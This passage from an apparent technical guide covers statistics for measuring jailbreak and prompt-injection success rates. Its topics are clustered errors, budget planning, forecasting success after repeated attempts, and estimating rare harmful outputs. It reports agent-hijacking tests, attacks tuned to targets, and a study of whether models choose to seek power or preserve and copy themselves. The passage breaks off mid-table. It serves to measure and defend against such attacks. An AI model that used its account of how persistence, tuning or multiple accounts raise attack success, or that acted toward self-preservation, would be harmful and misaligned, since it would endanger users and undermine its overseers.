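The formula for many prompts assumes that the tester drew each one independently. But red teams often write several paraphrases of each goal or fill one template with several topics, and prompts that share a goal or template tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call a group of prompts like this a cluster.

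A clustered standard error allows for this. The tester subtracts the overall rate from each prompt's result, adds up these differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total and adds the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum divided by the number of prompts:

clustered standard error = √(Σ<sub>clusters</sub> (sum of differences in the cluster)²) / *m*

For example, a test might use 100 prompts, ten from each of ten templates. If all the prompts from two templates succeed and all the others fail, the success rate is 20%. The deviations from that rate add up to 10 × 0.8 = 8 for each successful template and 10 × (−0.2) = −2 for each failed one. The squares of these totals sum to 2 × 64 + 8 × 4 = 160, so the standard error is √160/100, or 12.6 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 4.0. The larger figure is the same as for ten independent prompts, because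 the other 90 added no information.

Real clusters are usually less extreme. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests with several questions per passage. The clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one on one test and 10% larger on the other. He recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

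*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) directly measured how much clustering increases the uncertainty of a score, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

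Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters because they estimate how much clusters differ using only the clusters in the test. Qiu found that with ten templates, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. On 40 programming tasks drawn from two software projects, the figure was 53%.

Earlier results can supply the missing information. Let *ρ* be the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between clusters. With *v* prompts per cluster, the tester multiplies the ordinary standard error by

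√(1 + (*v* − 1)*ρ*)

In Qiu's data, *ρ* was 0.74, so with ten problems per template the intervals had to be 2.77 times as wide. This correction brought coverage for single-attempt scores on the concentrated tests to between 93% and 98%, but coverage for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts still fell as low as 76%. The same correction may therefore be inadequate for ASR@N.

Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster, and the formula gives the same answer as before. In the invented example, *ρ* is 0.09/0.16, or 0.56. Using ten runs per prompt multiplies the pooled error by 2.46, from 1.3 points to 3.1.

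### The bootstrap and hierarchical models

Some measures have no convenient formula for their standard error. The bootstrap estimates it by resampling the data:

1. From the *m* prompts in the log, draw *m* at random, allowing the same prompt to appear more than once. Keep all the runs of each prompt together.
2. Recalculate the success rate, or any other measure of interest.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

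If the prompts come in clusters, the tester draws whole clusters instead. The method suits ASR@N and rates corrected for judge error, where several sources of uncertainty combine. It gives no useful interval when the log contains no successes, because every resample also contains none and the interval again runs from 0% to 0%.

A hierarchical model estimates each group's rate and the spread between groups at the same time. It assumes that the groups' rates come from a common distribution, so it moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, which is called partial pooling. The estimates for groups with little data move furthest.

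In a simplified, invented example, a tester believes that success rates vary between harm categories around an average of 20%, and weights this belief as if it came from ten earlier attempts, two of them successful. A category with no successes in five attempts then gets an estimate of 2/15, or 13%, instead of zero. A category with 40 successes in 100 attempts gets 42/110, or 38%, which is close to its measured 40%. A full hierarchical model also estimates the average and spread of the categories' success rates from the data.

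*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a software package, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for fitting such models. The paper recommends it particularly for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The package uses Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution describing what the tester considers plausible before the test. The result is a credible interval, which has a stated probability of containing the true rate if the model and prior are right. The software finds this interval by simulation, so the user has to check that several independent simulations agree.

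The choice of statistical model can change the overall rate as well as its uncertainty. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model gives an overall score of about 66%, midway between the two domain scores, because it weights the domains equally. That weighting is a choice, though the package's developers present the lower score as the correction of an overestimate. A red team should derive its weights from the goal distribution rather than accept those the model implies.

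NIST demonstrates a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models. It produced narrower intervals than simple averaging for performance on the wider set of questions. The extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data, though the method provides ways to check some of them. It can also separate variance between questions from variance within them, which testers need to do when planning.

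### The dispute over simple formulas

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, clustered where necessary, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues reply that specialized tests often contain only tens of questions, that intervals based on the theorem are then usually too narrow, and that the bootstrap also performs poorly in small samples. For simple cases they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, since both are easy to compute and do no worse in large samples. For small clustered tests, only their Bayesian clustered model reached the right coverage across sample sizes. Luettgau and colleagues argue that error bars and standard significance tests cannot fix the conventional approach, because evaluation data seldom meet its assumptions.

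The two positions are closer than they seem. Miller states that his formulas assume a large number of questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions.

For red teaming, however, the total number of runs is the wrong criterion for choosing an interval. The normal interval has a negative lower limit whenever a test of 14 or more runs, even 10,000, produces one, two or three successes. A large test of a well-defended system can therefore need the Wilson interval as much as a small test does.

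The case for Bayesian methods is strong, but slightly weaker than the simulations suggest, because Bowyer and colleagues mostly generated their data from the distributions those methods assumed. When they also tried data that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally contained the true value at least as often as the normal-approximation intervals.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. After no successes in ten runs, a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives an average estimate of 8.3%. A developer whose prior belief is equivalent to one success in 100 earlier runs would get 0.9%, and that lower estimate would come almost entirely from the prior. Testers who use an informative prior should publish it with the raw counts so that readers can repeat the calculation with a different one.

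*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes the statistics tool evalstats, mostly keeps to non-Bayesian methods, but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian ones. It treats the choice between the two approaches as a smaller risk than publishing no uncertainty or analysing a language model's raw verdicts as if they were correct. That seems right for most red teams. A Wilson interval suits independent prompts that are each run once, and a clustered standard error suits a test with many clusters and plenty of successes. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the test has many small groups, or too few clusters for the simpler methods.

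### Planning the budget

A small pilot provides the numbers needed to plan the main test. The figures below are invented.

1. **Set the target.** Choose the estimand and the precision the decision requires. An interval of plus or minus 3 points needs a standard error of about 1.5 points.

2. **Run a pilot.** Draw prompts in the same way as for the main test, and run each two or three times under the configuration that users will encounter. One run per prompt cannot separate the two variances. If the prompts come in clusters, include whole clusters. Suppose the pilot runs 100 independent prompts three times each: 69 never succeed, 12 succeed once, 9 twice and 10 every time. The overall rate is 60/300, or 20%.

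3. **Estimate the within-prompt variance.** For each prompt, calculate *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *r*/(*r* − 1), then average over all the prompts. The last factor corrects for the small number of runs. Each of the 21 prompts with mixed results contributes 1/3 and the others contribute nothing, so *W* is 7/100, or 0.07.

4. **Estimate the between-prompt variance.** Calculate the sample variance of the 100 prompt averages, which is 0.114, and subtract *W*/*r*, the part that chance explains. This leaves a *B* of about 0.09. If the answer is negative, use zero.

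5. **Divide the budget.** If preparing a new prompt costs *c*<sub>prompt</sub> and each run, including judging, costs *c*<sub>run</sub>, Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs per prompt as

   *r* = √(*W* × *c*<sub>prompt</sub> / (*B* × *c*<sub>run</sub>))

If a specialist's prompt costs £10 and a run costs 50p, the best number of runs per prompt is 3.9, or about four. A budget of £6,000 then pays for 500 prompts run four times each, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The exact number of runs matters little, because one run each of 571 prompts would give 1.7 points and ten runs each of 400 prompts would give 1.6. If software writes the prompts at almost no cost, it is best to run each one once.

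6. **Reserve runs for individual prompts if they matter.** Measuring a single attack's 10% success rate to within 5 points takes about 138 runs, so choose a few important attacks for this treatment and report them separately from the overall rate.

7. **Fix the stopping rule.** *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding samples until the credible interval reaches a width chosen in advance. Whatever the rule, write it down before the main test, because stopping when the result looks good distorts the error rates, as a later section explains.

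8. **Report enough to check the interval.** Give the rate, the interval and the method behind it, the numbers of prompts, clusters and runs, both variances, and the judge's error rates. A result might read: "20.0% average success per attempt (95% interval 17.1% to 22.9%, for new prompts from the same goal distribution), from 500 independently drawn prompts run four times each."

A pilot with no successes gives zero for both variances, so steps 3 to 5 provide no guidance. The tester can use the rule of three instead. The tester needs about 300 independent prompts without a success to show that the average rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

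## Estimating the success of an attacker who keeps trying

In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an early test of persistent attackers. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks were indirect prompt injections meant to hijack the agent into carrying out the attacker's task. The test had two main results.

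First, preparation can make an attacker much more successful. The team and the UK AI Security Institute used a random subset of the tasks in a simulated workplace to develop new attacks, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, which nobody had tuned them for.

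The team tested repeated attempts at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt at each task succeeded 57% of the time on average, and making 25 attempts at each raised the average to 80%.

Developers have replaced that model several times since, so the percentages are out of date, but the 80% is still instructive because it is surprisingly low. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have been nearly 100%. Some of the attacks must therefore have had little chance of working, however often the team repeated them.

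### Why a one-attempt rate does not determine ASR@N

As an earlier example showed, lists of requests with the same average success rate per attempt can have very different success rates after repeated attempts. If ten requests average 10% per attempt, ASR@25 is 93% when all ten are equally hard, but only 10% when one always succeeds and the other nine never do.

For a list of requests with success probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected result is

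ASR@*N* = 1 − average of (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup>

When the average one-attempt success rate is 10%, ASR@25 can be anywhere from 10% to 93%. It is highest when every request has the same probability of success, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, the probability that all *N* attempts fail, is a convex function of *p*, so any spread in the probabilities raises its average. It can't be below 10%, because 25 attempts at a request can't do worse than one. To estimate ASR@25, the tester therefore has to learn how the probabilities vary between requests.

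This variation matters when an attacker persists with one goal, such as a fraudster's goal of getting one particular customer's address. Another attacker might be satisfied with any harmful reply, for example to post something embarrassing online. If that attacker picks a request at random each time, the chance of success is 10% per attempt on either list, and so 93% within 25 attempts.

### Deriving a forecast from a small test

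Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes 1,000 attempts at every request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SABER, a method that estimates the variation between requests from about 100 attempts at each and uses it to extrapolate to ASR@1000. The derivation has four steps.

The first is to choose a shape for the variation. SABER assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose density at *p* is proportional to

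*p*<sup>*α*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*β*−1</sup>

The average is *α*/(*α* + *β*). The parameter *α* determines the shape of the density near zero. When *α* is below 1, the density rises steeply as the probability of success approaches zero, which means that many requests have a very small but nonzero chance of succeeding.

The second step is to fit *α* and *β* to the data. If the tester makes *n* attempts at a request, and its success probability comes from the Beta distribution, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

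C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + *α*, *n* − *k* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*)

This formula is the beta-binomial distribution, where B(*a*, *b*) is the beta function, the integral of *x*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>*b*−1</sup> from 0 to 1. Standard software can find the *α* and *β* that make the observed counts most probable. No successes in 100 attempts is then evidence that a request's probability of success is small, but the tester doesn't have to treat it as zero.

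The third step is to work out how many requests survive *N* attempts. Averaging (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> over the Beta distribution gives

1 − ASR@*N* = B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*)

For large *N*, the right-hand side is close to *cN*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *c* depends on *α* and *β* but not on *N*. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by the same factor, 10<sup>−*α*</sup>. It arises because the requests still unbroken after *N* attempts are mostly those with a success probability below about 1/*N*, and under a Beta distribution the share of requests below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>*α*</sup>. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains more generally that the chance of continued failure falls exponentially for any single request, but the average over requests falls much more slowly because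 the easy ones drop out early and leave the hard ones.

The last step removes *c*. The tester has already measured ASR@*n*, so dividing the power law at *N* by the power law at *n* cancels the constant:

ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*)(*n*/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. It was the most accurate of their three versions in most of their tests, probably because starting from a measured value reduces the error when the true distribution isn't quite Beta.

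### A worked example

Suppose a test finds that 60% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and the fitted *α* is 0.3 (both numbers are invented). The forecast for 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.4 × (100/1,000)<sup>0.3</sup> = 1 − 0.4 × 0.50 = 80%

Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target. For 95%, it is

100 × (0.4/0.05)<sup>1/0.3</sup> = 102,400

A larger *α* makes the risk grow faster. With an *α* of 0.6, the attacker would reach 95% after only 3,200 attempts. Feng and colleagues' formulas contradict their remark that a small *α* makes the risk grow rapidly.

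Small errors in *α* affect the forecast of how many attempts an attacker needs much more than the forecast of the success rate after a given number of attempts. If the true *α* were 0.25 or 0.35 instead of 0.3, ASR@1000 would be 78% or 82%, which hardly changes the conclusion, but the number of attempts needed for 95% would be about 410,000 or 38,000.

Feng and colleagues calculate a confidence interval by putting the upper and lower limits for *α* into the anchored formula. This treats ASR@*n* as exact, but a 60% rate measured on 159 requests has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points as an estimate for the wider goal distribution. Testers who want to generalize beyond their list of requests can use the bootstrap described earlier, recalculating both *α* and ASR@*n* for each resample.

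Using more requests also improves the fit. In a simulation limited to 10,000 attempts, the researchers estimated *α* most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. But the forecast then has to start from ASR@10 and extrapolate further.

### How well the forecasts did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench in twelve set-ups, which combined three kinds of attack, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. In each set-up they drew 10,000 samples per request, enough to measure ASR@1000 accurately. They then gave the method only 100 of those samples per request and compared its forecast with the measured value.

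SABER's forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors average 1.66.) A simpler method, which puts each request's measured rate into the one-prompt formula and averages the results, missed by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as permanently safe, so its forecasts are bound to be too low. For random changes to the spelling and capitalization of requests, tried against GPT-4.1 mini, the ASR@1000 measured with one judge was 92.6%. The simpler method forecast 77.2% and SABER forecast 89.4%.

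The average error makes the method look slightly better than it is. The true ASR@1000 was above 92% in eight of the twelve set-ups, which left little room for a forecast to be wrong, and the lowest was 72%. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method would be on a well-defended system, where ASR@1000 might be 2%. Feng and colleagues also did not test the most expensive current models. The forecast was too low in nine of the twelve set-ups, by six points in the worst case, which is dangerous in a safety estimate because it understates the risk.

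In the same data, an attack's rank can depend on *N*. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, adding generated text to the end of the request had a higher one-attempt success rate than randomly changing the spelling. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they led by 93% to 75%. The fitted distributions imply one-attempt rates of about 27% for the added text and 15% for the random changes, with *α* at 0.16 for the added text and 0.37 for the random changes. The order reversed because the added text tended to work either often or hardly at all on a given request, so repeating it helped less.

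### Does the success rate really follow a power law?

Before SABER, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted a power law, −log(ASR) = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>, to attacks that send many randomly altered versions of each request, and used it to forecast results from a tenth as many samples. This curve and SABER's nearly coincide when ASR is close to 100%, because −log(ASR) is then close to 1 − ASR. At an ASR of a few percent the curves differ, and a tester who fits both could get quite different forecasts.

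Growth can also be faster than a power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), as summarized by the Kempner Institute at Harvard in June 2026, gives a condition that separates two patterns based on the safest requests in the set. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the surviving share falls as a power of *N*, which the researchers call polynomial growth in the success rate. If even the safest request has a minimum chance of failure on every attempt, the surviving share falls exponentially in the long run. With a minimum of 1%, for example, no more than 0.99<sup>*N*</sup> of the requests can survive, which is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

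In experiments by Halder and colleagues, plain repetition gave the slow pattern. Adding text designed to weaken a model's refusals could give the fast one, at least on weaker models. The researchers describe the match between their theory and the measurements as qualitative, so the result is a warning that a stronger attack can change the shape of the curve as well as its height, but it can't provide a number for a forecast.

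Biroli (2026) disputes both patterns in *Escaping Alignment*, arguing that the power law's exponent slowly increases with *N*. He attributes this to success probabilities being roughly log-normal across requests (their logarithms follow a bell curve), since a log-normal distribution has fewer near-impossible requests than a Beta distribution. If so, a forecast that holds *α* constant would be too low for large *N*. That would fit the direction of most of SABER's errors, though nobody has shown that holding *α* constant causes them.

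He also suggests that the exponential pattern may come from the length of the list. Any finite list has a hardest request, and if that request has even a small chance of succeeding, the surviving share must eventually fall exponentially. A tester could therefore see an exponential pattern on 100 requests where a much longer list would still show something close to a power law.

Biroli's own five-parameter model extrapolated from at most 100 altered versions of each request to 10,000, much further than SABER's tests did. However, he tested it on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, he added random noise directly to the tested model's internal representation of the input, which someone with black-box access can't do, although he found the same structure when he altered characters. The dispute is too recent for anyone to have settled it on a large hosted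 system.

Testers can look for the problem in their own data by plotting the logarithm of the surviving share against the logarithm of *N*. A power law gives a straight line with slope −*α*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Those figures form a curve on this plot. A straight line through the first two points would have predicted 54% at 100 attempts, nine points too low. Some bending is normal at small *N* even when the Beta distribution is right, because the power law holds only once *N* is fairly large. The safest check is to make ten times as many attempts on a random subset of the requests and compare the results with the forecast.

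### Where real attackers depart from the model

All these curves describe an attacker who keeps sampling from the same attack, against an unchanging system, without learning anything. An attacker who studies the replies can do better. CAISI's tuned attacks, for example, had a higher success rate because of preparation, not repetition. Biroli excludes such iterative attacks from his model. A forecast for random spelling changes therefore applies only to that attack. A team worried about skilled attackers needs to fit the curve to its strongest attack, or count each complete search as a single attempt.

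These formulas also require the attempts to be independent. If earlier messages affect a chatbot's replies, one refusal can make the next more likely, or a partial answer can make a full one easier to get. Testers who use the formulas should therefore start each attempt in a new conversation, although real users may keep trying in the same one.

The fitted *α* applies only to the set of requests, target, attack and judge used to estimate it. It does not carry over to a new model version, and adding fifty mild requests to the list changes the distribution and therefore every forecast.

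A Beta distribution also implies that every request will succeed eventually, since none has a probability of exactly zero. Real products may have requests that an attack can never get through, for instance because a filter blocks a particular word every time. Feng and colleagues offer an extension for this. If a share *π* of requests is unbreakable, then

ASR@*N* = (1 − *π*)(1 − *cN*<sup>−*α*</sup>)

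and the success rate levels off at 1 − *π*. If 10% of the requests in the worked example were unbreakable, the attacker would never reach 95%, after 102,400 attempts or any other number. A small test has trouble telling an unbreakable request from a very hard one, because both give no successes. The Beta distribution passed the researchers' test of fit in nine of the twelve set-ups, and the others tended to have too many requests at one extreme or the other.

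The judge can cause the reverse error, since its false positives accumulate over repeated samples and eventually make a safe request look broken. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how many of the extra successes they found under repeated sampling are harmful answers that the model usually suppresses, and how many are incoherent replies that the judge wrongly counted as successes. They suspect that suppression explains at least some of them. A team extrapolating to large *N* should have people read some of the successes that appeared only after many samples, because those determine the shape of the curve.

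Operators can also stop an attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failed attempt the operator bans the account with probability *d*. Let *S* be the chance that the attacker ever succeeds from that account. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, escapes a ban and is back where they started, so

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

which gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

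With invented values of 1% for *p* and 5% for *d*, *S* is 17%, whereas an attacker who faced no bans would be certain to succeed eventually. An attacker with ten accounts would have an 84% chance of success. Bans are therefore much less effective if new accounts are easy to open.

Rate limits slow an attacker down. At one attempt a minute, the 102,400 attempts in the worked example would take 71 days for each request. An operator can use such limits to choose a realistic *N* before forecasting.

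*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual ASR counts an attack that succeeds on its first query the same as one that uses its whole budget, and proposes reducing the credit for each success according to the number of extra steps it took. This is convenient for ranking attacks by efficiency. It is less useful to an operator because a single discounted score, unlike the full curve, doesn't show the chance of success at the number of attempts the operator would allow.

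### What developers publish

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, gives attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. One set of results comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. It contains 28 scenarios in which planted instructions try to make an agent do irreversible harm, and 1,130 attacks that were selected because they worked on several models. The last column below is calculated from the first and shows what the result for 15 attempts would have been if every attempt had independently had the same chance of success.

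| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all were equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

For all three models, success grew more slowly than the equal-chance calculation predicts, as expected when some scenarios are harder than others. The gap between models also depends on the number of attempts. Sol's rate was about 15 times that of Opus 5 with one attempt and ten times with 15 attempts. A reader who compared Opus 5's rate with 15 attempts (2.0%) to Sol's rate with one attempt (3.1%) might think the two models were close.

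Even comparisons within a column have limits. Anthropic ran the Claude models without additional safeguards but ran the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. If so, the underlying models could differ by more than the figures in the table do. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the figures don't measure how often an attacker who tuned attacks against each model would succeed. With only 28 scenarios, small differences could easily be due to chance, such as the one between 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against comparing the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because that model was among the targets in the contest that produced the attacks.

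In other tests from the same document, the attackers had learned from earlier attempts. The document reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. These results are for models that reason before acting and have no additional safeguards.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
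| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |

Opus 5 had nearly the same per-attempt rate in coding and computer use, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The 0.54% rate in computer use comes from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If every coding attempt against Opus 4.8 had the same 7.03% chance of success, the attacker would have broken every scenario many times over, but 17 of the 40 were never broken.

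The two measures can even move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects the material an agent retrieves, the share of coding attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a reader who saw only one measure could conclude that the safeguard had helped or done harm, depending on which measure it was.

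These rates are not comparable with those from the 28-scenario benchmark or Anthropic's browser test, because the scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts all differ. The browser test allowed ten attempts per scenario, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios. Anthropic also calls the threat model for these adaptive tests deliberately permissive. For example, the computer-use attacker could practise on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers seldom know the system they will face and risk detection with each attempt.

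Figures of this kind are not yet standard. VentureBeat contrasted OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, an older model, with an outside evaluation by the testing company Promptfoo, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attacks ran over several turns of conversation. The system card had no equivalent measure. But Promptfoo's two figures are not points on an ASR@*N* curve either, because building on earlier replies is a different attack from resending the same message. For outsiders to draw the curve, a developer would need to publish the number of attempts and successes for each scenario under one fixed attack. They could then fit *α*, check the forecast and compare two models at the same *N*.

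## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

SABER extrapolates from one attacker's repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests. A popular product also faces millions of people who each send it something slightly different. Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's replies is harmful. A tester who collects 10,000 replies has only a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one, but an operator whose chatbot gives a billion replies should expect 1,000.

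| Failure probability per reply | Chance of seeing a failure in 10,000 tests | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 1 |

The expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by the number of uses. In the last row, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses is 63%.

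Ordinary testing can't close this gap at a reasonable cost. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million independent replies without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million, and 3 billion to show that it is below one in a billion. At a tenth of a penny per reply, the larger test would cost £3 million, excluding the cost of judging the replies. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the rate of failures they haven't seen, either by extrapolating from near misses or by making failures common in an altered copy of the model and correcting for the alteration.

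### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a refusal can hide very different levels of risk. One refused query might produce a harmful reply once in a hundred tries and another once in a billion. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method forecasts how high the largest elicitation probability will be among many more queries than the tester has tried:

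1. Draw a sample of queries from the kind the product will receive, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate *S*(*ψ*), the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, which is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The paper's printed formula has the sign of *b* reversed.)
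5. Convert that score back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The transformation spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has a score of −1.93, and one in two has a score of 0.37. Every score also converts back to a number between 0 and 1, so the line always forecasts a valid probability.

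The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distribution. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training, so the main reason to trust the choice is how well the forecasts turned out.

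The method assumes that, if we write each probability as 10<sup>−*k*</sup>, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies *k* by the same fraction. In this invented example, the fitted line gives a largest probability of 10<sup>−4</sup> for 100 queries and 10<sup>−3</sup> for 1,000, so the fraction is 3/4.

| Queries | *k* | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
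| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Small errors in the slope change the forecast substantially. If *k* still started at 4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.9% with a fraction of 0.8 and 4.2% with a fraction of 0.7.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when each of the *n* queries is answered once. This risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a bad reply. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, the aggregate risk is 63%.

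### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned harmful information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues used small samples of these queries to forecast results for much larger samples, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all of which are now old.

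For worst-query risk, the researchers forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. It fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with samples of 100 queries to 1.3 with samples of 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

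The paper also reports that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts are therefore usually informative but occasionally useless, and the method doesn't supply a confidence interval to help testers tell them apart. Its errors tended towards caution, since it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

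Forecasts were off by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude for behaviour frequency and 1.3 for aggregate risk. No test extrapolated more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to hold for billions of queries, but this is hard to check before release.

In most of these experiments, the "bad output" was one fixed sentence, or a keyword within it, because the chance of a particular sentence can be calculated from a model's token probabilities without any sampling. This misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that contained the keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they simply assumed that the worst query in the sample would remain the worst. The error was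 much lower than in the other experiments, but the probabilities were also much larger, which left less room for error, and the largest set had only 10,000 queries.

The team also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere. They combined 100,000 system prompts with two-option questions about such actions. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude on individual questions, and 0.19 in the harder cases where no sampled system prompt made the bad option more likely than the other.

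*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself so that its highest risk scores fit the forecast more closely. The training applies a correction only when it would also lower the model's risk score on that task, because otherwise the model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

### How importance sampling works

Forecasting the riskiest query still requires an estimate of each query's elicitation probability, and a probability of one in 10,000 takes a great many replies to measure. Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. Each harmful reply then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it. With *k* replies from the copy, the estimate is

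(1/*k*) × Σ *P*(reply) / *R*(reply), summed over the harmful replies

where *P* is the reply's probability under the original model and *R* its probability under the copy. A reply that the copy writes 2,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/2,000, so on average the two effects cancel.

Suppose a model can give only two harmful replies to a certain query, A and B, with a total probability of one in 10,000. The table shows invented numbers for two altered copies of the model.

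| Reply | Original model | First copy | Weight | Second copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.009% | 18% | 0.0005 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
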